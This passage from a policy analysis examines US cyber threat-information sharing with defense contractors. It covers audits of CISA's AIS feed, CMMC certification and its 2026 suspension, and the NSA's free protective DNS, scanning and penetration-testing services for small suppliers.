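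The department's inspector general has audited the feed repeatedly. DHS OIG's *Biennial Report on DHS’ Implementation of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2017) describes an agency, interviewed by the auditors, that received 11,447 indicators in 2016 and found two or three of them malicious and connected to an incident. Any one agency will never encounter most of the world's malicious domains, so a low rate alone does not show that the feed is poor. But participants complained of false alarms and repetition, and they often could not tell whether an indicator was a request to act or just information.

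Later audits found more participants and more indicators but little improvement in quality. In DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), 11 of 17 participants said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. Six had to add information from other sources, and five called the program effective or helpful. Only two of 188 participants shared indicators in 2017, and nine of 252 in 2018. The program had no dedicated staff, and by 2018 its manager could give it only a fifth of her time.

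Participation then collapsed, as these figures from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) show:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and countermeasures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

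Volume fell in 2022 mainly because one federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million indicators, stopped. Volume recovered in 2024 mainly because one private company, a security platform, joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection. Without that company, the public collection would have held about 545,000 indicators, barely more than the year before. The 2024 total of 10.3 million also seems to count most entries twice, because it adds the public collection to a federal one that received the same company's indicators.

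CISA, which now runs AIS, spends about $1 million a month on it. That is roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024, or about what a leading vendor's cheapest subscription cost a few years earlier. This figure somewhat overstates the cost per recipient, because some participants pass the feed on to their own customers or members. Ten of the 135 participants the auditors most recently questioned replied. All ten considered the feed useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. CISA agreed to weigh the feed's costs and benefits by June 30, 2026.

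### The 95 percent statement

DCISE's indicators should be more relevant to a contractor than those in AIS, since many of them come from other contractors. Its director, Kalka, said in an interview that the program's threat data was 95 percent unique compared with commercial sources (Host, 2026, *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*). The article's summary gives the figure as "up to 95 percent", which could describe the best month or comparison rather than the usual one.

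Neither version comes with a method. Kalka did not name the commercial sources, say who had compared them with DCISE's data, or give the dates. It also matters what DCISE counted. Hackers can give a malicious program a new hash by changing one character, so a list of hashes from different victims may be almost entirely unique and still useless to the next victim. Timing matters too. If a vendor lists a domain three weeks after DCISE does, the domain was unique for those three weeks, and a member that blocked it at once had an advantage. A domain that no vendor ever lists may belong to spies who attack only missile makers, or DCISE may have listed it by mistake.

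Even if the number is exactly right, it is ordinary. By the same measure, one of the two vendors that Bouwman and colleagues studied had a feed that was 87 percent unique compared with its rival's, and the other vendor's feed was 98.7 percent unique.

Kalka's statement about a list of indicators also doesn't contradict the 2011 trial, which measured how many detections such lists produced. Carnegie Mellon researchers found that only two of the trial's 52 detections depended on NSA data that the companies lacked.

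DCISE could settle the matter by repeating the 2011 comparison. It would take a year of confirmed attacks that members detected with its indicators and check whether each member's paid feeds contained the same indicator on the day of detection. The share missing from paid feeds would probably be well below 95 percent for a company like Lockheed Martin and much higher for a machine shop that buys no intelligence.

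### Indicators and context

People who pay for threat intelligence mostly want context, but all of these measures assess it only as a list. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. All 14 valued context, or information that helped them understand and explain an attack. Only half mentioned timeliness, and only three mentioned price. They preferred small, selective feeds because every false alarm takes an analyst's time, and they worried much less about what such feeds might miss. The sample is small and contains no American defense contractor, but the AIS participants also complained about missing background.

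For rotor-bids.example, the context would be that the hackers want landing-gear drawings, find engineers' names in conference programs, and log in with stolen passwords at night from rented American servers. A supplier that knows this can warn the engineers likely to be targeted, require a second proof of identity at login, and search its records for unusual night-time logins. These measures keep working after the hackers abandon the domain.

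The best argument for the government sharing secret information is that it can provide context and early warning. Vendors generally have nothing to report until someone has been attacked, whereas an agency that can read the hackers' messages may learn whom they intend to attack and why. Such warnings could come much earlier than public ones, since Mashood and Nabeel found that public tools often take months to flag a malicious domain. Secret sources could also correct vendors' guesses. When a bank asked four vendors about an advanced attacker it was facing, one knew nothing, and the bank's own evidence showed that another's theory was completely wrong.

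The main objection is that context is usually the hardest part to release, because information about a hacker's motives and plans reveals more about the agency's source than a domain name does. Homeland Security's auditors noted in 2017 that the background could stay classified even after the department had released the indicator. Vendors also sell context, in reports that employees can read without a clearance. There is no public count of how often a secret warning reached a company before the attackers did.

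Officials have lost some enthusiasm for classified indicators. CISA sent 2,315 of them to a small number of companies through ECS in 2023, then closed the service. It told DHS OIG that the indicators were "more costly in technology and manpower than any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that nobody had measured the successes. The Pentagon shared no classified indicators with private companies in 2023 or 2024, according to IC OIG, although that does not rule out classified briefings.

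These decisions are stronger evidence against the value of secret lists than against the value of secret context. On the available evidence, an agency would probably help contractors more by adding two releasable sentences about the hackers' aims and methods to a tear line than by adding another thousand domains. But a company needs someone who can act on those sentences. Lockheed Martin has a team of analysts for this, while at the forty-person hydraulics company the warning would go to a technician with other work to do. The smaller company might get more protection from a filter that blocked malicious domains automatically.

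## Small subcontractors as the weak point, 2018 to 2026

Hackers who want to know how a fighter's landing gear works can attack the prime contractor or a forty-person hydraulics company that has drawings of the fittings and far fewer defenders. Gonzales, Harting and colleagues (2020) judged in *Unclassified and Secure*, a study from the research organization RAND, that small defense firms were probably weak at checking users' identities, defending their networks, finding and patching software flaws, and responding to attacks.

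Small firms also have their own secrets. A supplier that has invented a better hydraulic seal, for example, may stay in business because nobody else can make it. Gonzales and colleagues argue that the reporting clause treats sensitive information as something a prime contractor passes down, and so tends to leave out knowledge that small suppliers develop themselves.

### How many small suppliers there are

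*Ensuring the Cybersecurity and Resilience of the Defense Industrial Base* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2020) reported that no rule required prime contractors to tell the Pentagon who their subcontractors were. The primes often don't know their whole supply chain themselves. A supplier may hide the source of an important part so that its customer can't buy from the source directly, and some small firms may not know that their products end up in weapons.

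There is therefore no official count by tier. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the whole industrial base at about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small. If about 50,000 are prime contractors, some 150,000 work only as subcontractors. Gonzales and colleagues estimated the number of companies by size instead:

| Annual revenue | Estimated companies |
|---|---|
| More than $500 million | 63 |
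| $100 million to $500 million | 203 |
| Less than $100 million | 71,820 |

The first number is a count of companies that received more than $500 million from the Pentagon in fiscal year 2018. The researchers calculated the other two by assuming that defense suppliers have the same mix of sizes as all American businesses. This assumption is rough because the whole economy includes many businesses unlike defense suppliers, such as restaurants and hair salons.

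Estimates of how many companies hold sensitive information differ even more. Around 2020, the Pentagon thought that at least 15,000 did, according to Inside Defense's *DOD cyber official looks ahead to expansion of intel sharing with contractors*. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reports that about 80,000 now need the level of certification meant for companies with controlled unclassified information. That is more than RAND's estimate for the entire industry.

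### The Navy theft of 2018

In early 2018, Chinese government hackers stole data on undersea warfare from the unclassified network of a single Navy contractor. That September, the Navy asked in a memo for a security plan in every future Navy contract. By December, the Secretary of the Navy was warning that attempts to steal critical information were becoming more severe and sophisticated. According to Gonzales and colleagues, Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, said that securing contractors' systems had been "a matter of trust and hope". In March 2019, the press reported on a review that described the Navy and its industry partners as "under cyber siege" by Chinese hackers.

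The main policy change was that officials stopped relying on contractors to certify for themselves that they followed the federal list of security requirements. In July 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not follow the list consistently and that the Pentagon had no process for verifying whether they did. By then, the Pentagon had announced that it would send outsiders to check. The Navy theft was only one reason for the change, since companies had been losing weapons data for more than a decade.

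### Why warnings miss these companies

Suppose DCISE had warned the hydraulics company about rotor-bids.example on the day the hackers registered it. To benefit, the company would need a filter that accepts new entries, as well as records of past traffic and someone to search them. Without these, the warning could be accurate, early and new to the company and still not make it safer. Gonzales and colleagues consider software that collects and analyzes traffic records essential for finding an intruder who is already inside, but think many small firms cannot afford to buy and run it.

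In 2020 the company could not have received the warning anyway, because the voluntary program still excluded firms without a clearance. Kalka told Inside Defense that about 700 contractors had joined. That was less than 5 percent of the 15,000 or more companies that held sensitive information, even if all 700 were among them.

By March 2024, about 1,500 companies were using DC3's voluntary services, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The Pentagon wants to help boost cybersecurity for small contractors* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of the industrial base. Stacy Bostjanick, the Pentagon official in charge of contractors' cybersecurity, said she looked forward to "having a problem with too many people in the program". Uncleared companies became eligible in April 2024.

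### The call for compulsory sharing

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to rethink national cyber strategy, proposed in March 2020 that every defense contract require participation in a threat-sharing program. Companies with better security would have to do more, and small companies would get incentives to take part. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to encourage prime contractors to disclose their subcontractors.

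Each company would have to let the NSA search the agency's foreign intelligence databases for information about the company. If the hackers had mentioned the hydraulics company in an intercepted conversation, the NSA could have found the name and warned the company directly.

Second, the commission proposed compulsory threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders who have already gotten past its defenses. Pentagon teams could do this after notifying the company, or the company could hire an approved private firm. Either way, the government would encourage companies to send the results to the Pentagon and the NSA, so that a discovery at one supplier could help others.

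Congress came close to requiring contractors to take part in threat sharing. The House and Senate drafts of the 2021 defense bill both included that requirement, for subcontractors as well as primes, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Security Provisions*. But the final act, passed over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, only told the Pentagon to assess whether a sharing program and a threat-hunting program were feasible and what resources they would need, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021). That April, C4ISRNET's *New defense industrial base cyber hardening requirements likely* (2021) still described new requirements as likely. The Pentagon has instead kept its sharing program voluntary and made more companies eligible.

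The commission's best argument for requiring companies to take part was that each one sees only the attacks on its own network. Hackers who try 40 suppliers may leave one small clue at each, and nobody can put the clues together if 39 of the suppliers don't take part. Voluntary programs also attract the companies that need them least, because large prime contractors have the staff to use and supply information.

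But even if the law required the hydraulics company to join, it could still have no analyst to read the warnings it received. It might also have little to report, since contractors who already had to report break-ins often couldn't say what had happened. Some suppliers might also give up defense work because of the cost of complying.

The two proposals that would have helped small suppliers most did not require them to read a feed of indicators. Under the first, a company would consent to NSA searches for its name, and the agency would phone if it found hackers planning to attack the company. Even a company with no security staff could understand that warning. Consenting would cost almost nothing, although some owners would object to an intelligence agency looking them up. Under the second, threat hunting, outsiders would do the work of looking for intruders, but this would cost far more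 and give strangers access to the company's network.

### RAND's plan for government-supplied protection

Gonzales and colleagues proposed that the Pentagon give small suppliers security tools they couldn't afford, free or at a large discount. In return, participating companies would send data from those tools to a security operations center, where analysts watch many networks at once. Software would first remove employees' personal information, correspondence and protected defense information. The analysts would send back alerts and recommended actions.

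In one version, the Pentagon would run the center and connect it directly to suppliers' networks. In the other, private security firms would do the monitoring and pass data to a Pentagon center. The second version would probably cost more because it needs more centers, but it would reduce the risk of accidentally sending a company's secrets to the government. The researchers opposed putting the FBI in charge because its involvement could expose employees to unrelated criminal investigations.

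They thought the cheapest way to run the program might be to move suppliers' work to the cloud, on remote computers that the Pentagon would arrange and a commercial provider would maintain. The hydraulics company's engineers would open their drawings there without ever storing the files on their own machines. Hackers who broke into the office computers would find less to steal, though they could still try to log in to the cloud with an engineer's password.

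The plan also included a way to find hidden suppliers. Every company in the chain would tell the Pentagon whether it held controlled unclassified information and whether its immediate subcontractors did. The landing-gear company would name the hydraulics company to the Pentagon without having to reveal it to the prime contractor, its customer.

The main objection is that taxpayers would pay to protect private businesses. Gonzales and colleagues answered that companies have the police to help them against ordinary criminals, and that a small supplier has even less chance alone against a foreign state. This argument is persuasive for a company whose drawings the Pentagon needs to keep secret, but weaker for one that sells it ordinary bolts. The researchers agreed that only companies with important information should get the full benefits. They left a detailed cost estimate for later work.

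The Pentagon has tried parts of this plan on a small scale. Its 2020 budget included $15 million for a secure cloud for small contractors, Federal News Network reported. In July 2025 a cloud pilot run by its small business office had 75 participants, according to GAO. The NSA now provides some free security services.

### Certification

The Pentagon's biggest effort has been to check whether suppliers meet the security standards already in their contracts. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and simplified it in 2024 after small companies complained about the cost and complexity. The program has three levels:

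| Level | Information the company holds | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information about a federal contract | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside firm every three years if the information is defense-related; otherwise the company |
| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

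The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. That covers only the assessment, so a company that fails also has to pay for whatever security measures it lacks.

GAO reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon's plans covered six of the seven elements of a sound strategy but only partly covered the seventh, outside events that could upset the program. The country might not have enough assessors, and small companies might leave defense work to avoid the cost. The standards were also changing, and the program still used an edition of the federal security list that had been replaced in May 2024.

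Pentagon officials told GAO that they had not studied these risks because they could not control them, and that they could waive the assessments if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the underlying problems and, if frequent, could defeat the program's purpose. It recommended that the Pentagon assess the risks and plan for them, and the Pentagon agreed.

The shortage of assessors was easy to foresee. By December 2025, there were 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. If all 80,000 companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 a year, or more than one every working day. The Pentagon's program office also wanted about 113,000 of the department's acquisition employees to take an introductory course within a year of the program's start, but only 267 had done so by September 2025.

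### The suspension of July 2026

The first phase of CMMC, in which companies assessed themselves, began on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement a year later, but on July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended that phase and all later ones. According to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, the Pentagon cited evidence that high costs, too few assessors and complicated deadlines were driving small businesses out. GAO had warned about the first two problems four months earlier. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) includes an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

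The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review the program. On September 3 it ordered contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from solicitations and contracts, and the suspension was still in force in early October, according to Bright Defense's *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended* (2026). Companies must still meet the security standards, but for now most are again assessing themselves, a practice that certification was supposed to replace.

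Contractors don't fully trust those grades. CyberSheath's *2026 State of The Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a survey of 302 contractors, found that the average company gave itself 51 out of 110 points, and that confidence in the scores' accuracy had fallen to 65 percent. Only 1 percent said they were completely ready for certification. CyberSheath sells help with compliance, so it benefits when contractors worry, but the low scores are consistent with what the inspector general found in 2019. The threat of a lawsuit still gives companies a reason to be honest. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, warns that a company's score could become "Exhibit A" in a False Claims Act investigation.

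The suspension is easier to defend as a response to the shortage of assessors than as a security policy. If the Pentagon had required assessments that companies could not book, even suppliers with good security would have been shut out of contracts. But it could have kept outside assessments for the companies with the most sensitive drawings, and that would have required far fewer assessors.

### Basic security or more sharing

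On the day of the suspension, the NSA, the FBI, CISA and 15 foreign partner agencies warned that Russian hackers were targeting poorly configured routers across the defense industrial base, Byte Back reports. The warning was useful to companies that could fix their routers, but much less necessary for those that had already configured them properly. The Russian hackers who attacked cleared contractors from 2020 to 2022 also relied largely on guessed passwords and unpatched software. A small supplier should therefore almost certainly spend its first few thousand dollars for security on stronger logins and prompt updates instead of threat intelligence.

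Basic security has limits too. In the SolarWinds attack, the companies that updated promptly were the ones that received the malicious code. The best help they could get was a warning from someone who had already found it. There is also no public comparison of break-ins at certified and uncertified companies, so the benefit of certification is as unproven as the benefit of sharing. RAND found in a study for the Air Force that companies don't agree on what the best security practices are.

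The government's choice is different from the supplier's because sharing is much cheaper than paying for suppliers' security. CISA's automatic feed costs about $12 million a year. The average contractor in CyberSheath's survey spends $155,204 a year on security, so closing the feed would pay for the security of about 77 such companies. Spending that much on each of the 80,000 companies needing the middle level of certification would cost more than $12 billion a year. Cutting the sharing programs would therefore do little to solve the problem of small suppliers.

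A large new sum would probably do more good spent on basic protection than on more threat indicators, if the Pentagon spent it selectively. The Pentagon would first have to identify the 1,000 small suppliers with the most valuable drawings. At the same average cost, it could then pay for security at those companies for about $155 million a year.

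## The NSA's free security services from 2020

In the spring of 2020, the Pentagon began paying for a website filter for a group of defense contractors, and the NSA supplied part of the list of sites to block. Such a filter suits a company like the forty-person hydraulics supplier because it works even if nobody has time to read warnings. FCW's *NSA launches pilot program to secure defense contractors* (2020) describes a test for small and medium-sized firms, with a commercial company running the filter. Six weeks in, Anne Neuberger, who led the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the filter had already blocked malicious activity.

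That December the NSA opened the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center to run such services and exchange intelligence with industry. The center occupies 36,000 square feet of unclassified space just outside the agency's fence, according to The Record's *NSA touts collaboration wins following year of massive hacks*. The headquarters inside the fence is mostly closed to people without clearances.

### Why the NSA began to run services

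The NSA had usually given its threat information to other agencies, which passed it on to companies. Morgan Adamski, then the center's director, said in SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos* that the agency wanted its experts to talk directly with the people defending the networks. Adamski said that information now reached companies within minutes or hours instead of weeks or months. At that speed, a warning about rotor-bids.example would arrive well before the hackers sent their emails, but Adamski did not say how often the center shared information that quickly.

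Bailey Bickley, who leads the center's work with contractors, told ClearanceJobs that the NSA also wanted information from the companies because it "rightly" lacks a view of how foreign hackers attack American networks. Reuters' *Amid big hacks, U.S. spy agency touts collaboration center with private industry* (2021) reports that the agency hoped to learn about active hacking campaigns from the companies under attack. *The Cybersecurity 202* (2021), a newsletter, cites the backlash to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures as one reason for the NSA's new openness.

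The government could also help suppliers that had no one to act on a warning, either by running the defenses itself or by paying a vendor to run them.

### Large firms and small ones

In early 2024 the center had about 850 partners, including roughly 100 large businesses such as internet and cloud providers. Adamski's first priority was the biggest security companies, because one warning to such a company can protect all its customers. For example, NSA (2021) reported that the center told Microsoft in 2021 about five critical flaws in its Exchange email software so that the company could fix them. Suppliers that used Exchange benefited from the fixes even if they didn't know about the center.

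To share a finding, NSA staff choose the partners best placed to use it, pick out the parts a defender can act on, and lower the classification as far as they can. They then send it through a "collaboration channel", which may be an ordinary Slack or Microsoft Teams conversation. A channel can reach one company or a whole industry.

The NSA sometimes does more than exchange messages with companies. According to The Washington Times (2024), an NSA official told a security conference that the agency had learned hackers were targeting a capability offered by one of the center's partners. The agency bought one of the devices for its experts to examine while it worked with four companies to reduce the danger.

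Small contractors mostly use the center's free services. To qualify, a company needs an active Pentagon contract or subcontract, or access to nonpublic Pentagon information, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. It does not need a clearance. The company emails the center, which checks that it qualifies. The company then signs a short form, and commercial vendors help with the setup. This can take less than 30 minutes, though Bickley said a couple of days was more common because of the emails and scheduling.

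A company may use one service or all four. It does not have to report incidents to the center, but the 72-hour reporting rule in its Pentagon contract still applies.

### Protective DNS

A company's DNS lookups go to a server called a resolver, which its internet provider often runs. To use protective DNS, the company changes a setting so that its lookups go to the NSA's vendor instead, which in 2024 was Akamai. The owner of a contractor with 8 to 32 workers told the NSA that the change took 15 minutes.

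Akamai checks each domain name against lists built from its commercial customers' traffic and against the NSA's list. Bickley said the agency was adding about 100 indicators a week, drawn from intercepted communications, research and partners. NSA and CISA's *Selecting a Protective DNS Service* (2021) explains that protective DNS services usually also check the numerical address, so they may catch a new domain that leads to a known malicious server. When a name or address matches, the service can answer that no such site exists, show a page explaining the block, or send the computer to a harmless server.

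Suppose the NSA adds rotor-bids.example to its list the day after an analyst finds the domain in the intercepted conversation. When the hackers' email arrives the following Wednesday, an engineer at the hydraulics company clicks the link, but the fake login page doesn't load. Nobody at the company needs to receive a warning or know that a foreign state is interested in its drawings. The company's dashboard later shows that someone tried to reach the domain.

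The NSA calls its indicators "non-public", which suggests that it clears them before releasing them to the vendor. It therefore still has to decide whether blocking a domain might expose the NSA's source. Mixing its list with commercial ones helps protect the source, because hackers who notice the block can't easily tell which list caused it.

The company, however, can't examine the NSA's evidence for blocking a site. If a salesperson says that a blocked site belongs to a real customer, the company can add the site to its own list of permitted names, but it has to decide without that evidence. It may also misjudge how serious a block is. An employee may have clicked on an ordinary scam, which needs only a short conversation, or a program that spies installed months ago may be trying to send out drawings, which needs a full investigation.

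Protective DNS has an advantage over ECS, the Homeland Security service that used classified indicators, because providers can keep records of past lookups. If the NSA discovers a malicious domain late, those records can show which companies have already looked it up.

Like the carriers' DNS filter in 2011, protective DNS misses software that contacts a numerical address directly and hackers who log in with stolen passwords. Malicious software can also avoid it by using a different resolver, unless the company blocks other resolvers. An outside expert in Security Magazine's *NSA and CISA release cybersecurity information on protective DNS* warned against treating it as a "silver bullet", since careful attackers use domains with no bad reputation yet. The NSA's early knowledge could help most against those domains.

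For these reasons, Neuberger's 2020 claim that secure DNS would reduce the ability of 92 percent of malware attacks to operate should be treated with caution. Vavra (2020) reports that the figure came from the NSA's analysis of how malware receives commands. It probably describes how many attacks use domain names at some point, but a filter stops those attacks only if it recognizes the names as malicious.

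### Attack surface management

A company's attack surface includes every system that outsiders can reach over the internet, such as a mail server, a remote login page or a forgotten test server. For companies that enroll in this service, the NSA uses commercial scanners to find these systems and check them for known flaws and bad settings, according to DC3 (2024). The scans run from outside the company's network, so the company should have little or nothing to install.

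The company gets back a list of problems, ranked by severity and whether hackers are already exploiting them. The service uses intelligence mainly to produce this ranking. If the hydraulics company has 30 flaws and time to fix three this week, it helps to know which ones Chinese hackers are exploiting. The NSA and its vendor see only what a determined outsider could find, but they have it in organized form.

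This addresses a common problem. Bickley said that Chinese hackers still preferred to get in through publicly known flaws that companies had not patched (Infosecurity Magazine, *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program*, 2025).

The center also supported more than 50 shipping and air carriers that work for the US military. It found several with known software flaws and saw hackers trying to exploit them. The NSA reported that the carriers patched their systems within hours and confirmed that nobody had broken in.

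### Threat intelligence collaboration

This service most resembles the older sharing programs. The company and the NSA agree to keep each other's information confidential and set up a secure channel. The NSA sends nonpublic intelligence about hackers who target the defense industry, and the company's analysts can ask questions or describe what they have found. The company installs no filter or scanner, and the NSA learns only what the company chooses to send.

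In return, the company can get context that a blocklist leaves out. In 2024, for example, a security company gave the center intelligence about a campaign to deceive contractors' employees. The center warned the targeted companies, which could then check their networks for signs of the campaign and respond.

Hundreds of companies have enrolled. The NSA says the service has exposed and stopped active attempts by foreign states to break in, but doesn't say how many. A company the size of Lockheed Martin can make good use of it, but the hydraulics company has no analyst to take part in the discussions and would probably get more from the other three services.

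### Automated penetration testing

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a network. Companies usually hire specialists to do it, which is expensive. The NSA's version, which began as a 2023 pilot, gives small contractors NodeZero, a program made by Horizon3.ai. A contractor can set the program to behave like an outsider trying to get in or an employee trying to steal files. The contractor then gets a list of the weaknesses the program could exploit, fixes them and runs the test again to confirm that the fixes worked.

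Infosecurity Magazine reports that one research company with several Pentagon contracts joined in January 2025. Within five minutes, the testing program reached a shared folder of more than three million files, including very sensitive documents about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. Across 20,000 hours of testing, the program took a median of 13 minutes to gain control of the system that manages a network's accounts. It seldom needed advanced techniques to get login credentials.

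These tests need little or no secret intelligence. Their results support the view that many suppliers would gain more from fixing basic security flaws than from knowing what foreign hackers plan next.

A full set of results would also be valuable to a thief, because it shows how to reach a company's most sensitive files. The NSA's public description of the service does not cover who else can see the results. Bickley's totals show that the vendor or the agency collects at least summaries of them.

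### Growth

| Date | Partners of the center | Companies using its services |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Fewer than 10 | Pilot group |
| December 2021 | Over 100 | 40 on protective DNS |
| Early 2024 | About 850 | Over 325 on protective DNS |
| Late 2024 | Over 1,300 | 1,000 on at least one service |

The late 2024 figures are the latest official totals. Despite its headline, Infosecurity Magazine's 2025 article describes a plan to expand penetration testing from 200 companies to 1,000 that year, which is a separate count from those totals.

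The center grew quickly compared with the other programs. The Pentagon's voluntary exchange had about 700 members after 13 years, and ECS had 40 customers after three. Free services, simple forms and the lack of a clearance requirement probably explain much of the difference. But 1,000 companies is only 1 percent of the defense industrial base by the NSA's estimate, or half a percent by GAO's.

### What the published results measure

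Most of the center's numbers measure the work that the services did, rather than changes in companies' security or in what hackers managed to steal.

| Published result | Type |
|---|---|
| 74 billion lookups processed by February 2024 | Activity |
| 1 billion "malicious or suspicious" events blocked by December 2023 | Activity; the number of attacks prevented is unknown |
| Over a million network vulnerabilities identified by December 2023 | Activity |
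| 50,000 flaws found at 200 companies through penetration tests | Activity |
| More than 70 percent of those flaws fixed | Outcome, though some repairs might have happened anyway |
| Carriers patched their systems before a break-in | Outcome, for a few companies |

The count of a billion blocks comes from NSA's *National Secure Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2023). Two months later, Akamai reported blocking only about 20 million "potential threats" since its service began. It had also blocked 2.8 billion lookups that broke customers' own rules, such as a ban on gambling sites. The NSA's total may include some of these rule violations or an earlier vendor's blocks, but it is not a count of attacks by foreign spies.

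Even a count of malicious lookups is a poor measure of the number of attacks. The pilot blocked more than 13 million connections and flagged about 3,500 malicious domains, according to Security Magazine. If those domains account for the blocks, each was blocked about 3,700 times on average, which could easily be explained by infected machines repeatedly trying to connect. The NSA said in 2021 that the pilot had blocked 6.5 million malicious "domains", by which it almost certainly meant lookups.

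The center's program blocked 3.4 million threats for just over 20 companies that supply US forces in Europe, and 3.2 million of those blocks, or 94 percent, came directly from NSA indicators. In the 2011 trial, only two of 52 cases depended on NSA data that the companies lacked. The agency's lists may have improved since then, and small suppliers have fewer sources of their own. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the trial counted cases rather than blocks. The NSA also hasn't said how many of its indicators were already on commercial lists.

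The penetration tests provide better evidence. They found an average of 250 flaws at each company, and the companies fixed at least 175 of them, faster than is usual in the industry, Bickley said. Once a flaw is fixed, no hacker can use it, including those unknown to the NSA. But the other 75 or so may still have been open, and a hacker may need only one to break in.

### What the NSA can see

In the 2011 trial, officials promised that the NSA would not filter contractors' traffic or receive the malicious code that carriers caught. Under Protective DNS, however, the agency receives companies' lookup data and analyzes it to learn how foreign states are targeting contractors.

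Lookups reveal the names of the sites that a company's computers contact, but not the pages people read or the messages they send. The names alone might show that someone at the hydraulics company has visited a cancer clinic's website, or that the company is talking to a possible buyer. The owner agrees to this when signing up, but the employees may not know about it.

The NSA and CISA warn in their guide that any protective DNS provider can see its customers' lookups, and they advise companies to ask whether the provider will use this data for anything besides security. It is sensible to ask the NSA the same question.

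The agency's main answer is that nobody has to take part. Bickley said non-disclosure agreements protect what companies share. Kristina Walter, who became the center's chief in 2024, told The Washington Times that its work with companies had no role in offensive cyber operations. She also rejected the idea that cooperating makes a company a target, saying foreign hackers were already attacking these companies.

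Walter's second point is persuasive for a missile supplier, but the first is easier to doubt. Defense Daily's *NSA Collaboration With DIB Paying Dividends For Cybersecurity In Other Sectors* reports that Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said combining contractors' information with intercepted communications had led to some large efforts at disruption. Disruption can be purely defensive, as when a cloud provider closes a hacker's account, so both officials may be right. These answers don't cover how long the NSA keeps the lookups or which of its other offices can search them.

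A company might also worry that the center's findings could be used against it. Working with the center is voluntary, but a non-disclosure agreement does not give the company legal immunity. If the company tells the Pentagon that its network meets the required standards while it has a report of flaws it hasn't fixed, the report could help prove in a False Claims Act case that the company knew its statement was false. The safest response is to fix the flaws, and the legal risk is a poor reason to avoid looking for them.

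A company that still objects can buy a similar filter from a commercial provider, but it would not necessarily get the NSA's own indicators. The NSA and CISA's guide compares nine such providers.

### Staff cuts and the missing audit

In 2025 the Trump administration told the NSA to cut 8 percent of its civilian workforce, including people who work on cyber defense, according to The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles*. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) reports that the agency had met its goal of about 2,000 departures by December. The agency also faced vacant leadership posts and program cuts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025).

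It is not publicly known how many of those people worked at the center, or whether its budget changed. Protective DNS could probably survive a loss of staff because Akamai runs it and has its own lists, although the NSA's additions might slow down. Threat intelligence collaboration is more vulnerable because it depends on NSA analysts answering companies' questions. The agency's website still listed the contractor services in October 2026 (NSA, 2026). It says they are free because the Pentagon "currently funds them", which does not commit the Pentagon to future funding.

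No public audit has tested whether the services work. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists 14 audits, evaluations and inspections from April to September 2025, and none names the center. The title of one, "Evaluation of NSA Processes", is too general to show whether it covered the center. GAO's 2026 review of contractors' cybersecurity dealt with the certification program instead.

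The inspector general's list does include an outside audit of the NSA's information security program. The auditors made 13 findings and concluded that the program did not meet the government's definition of effective as of May 31, 2025, because managers did not enforce policies consistently. The result matters because the agency collects lists of other organizations' security flaws, though it is not evidence that anyone stole contractors' data from the agency.

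The Pentagon already has much of the data it would need to test properly whether the services reduce break-ins. The NSA knows when each company enrolled, and DC3 receives the incident reports that contractors must file. Matching the two would show whether companies reported fewer successful break-ins after enrolling than similar companies that had yet to enroll. Companies with better tools also notice more intrusions, so researchers would have to correct for this, perhaps by counting thefts that investigators discovered independently.

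## The Pentagon program opens to more companies, 2024 to 2026

While the NSA was signing up small suppliers that had no clearance, the Pentagon's DIB Cybersecurity Program was still turning them away. In 2022 it received 266 applications, 45 percent of them from companies that did not qualify. The Department of Defense (2023) cited this figure when it proposed to admit contractors without clearances. In 2016 the program had received only 80 applications, 10 percent of them from ineligible companies. Between 2016 and 2022, total applications more than tripled, but those from eligible companies only doubled, from 72 to about 146.

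The Department of Defense (2024) dropped the clearance requirement in a final rule that took effect on April 11, 2024. A contractor can now join if it owns or operates an unclassified system that handles covered defense information. The forty-person hydraulics company qualifies because its workstations hold drawings of military fittings. Without a clearance, it receives only the unclassified material.

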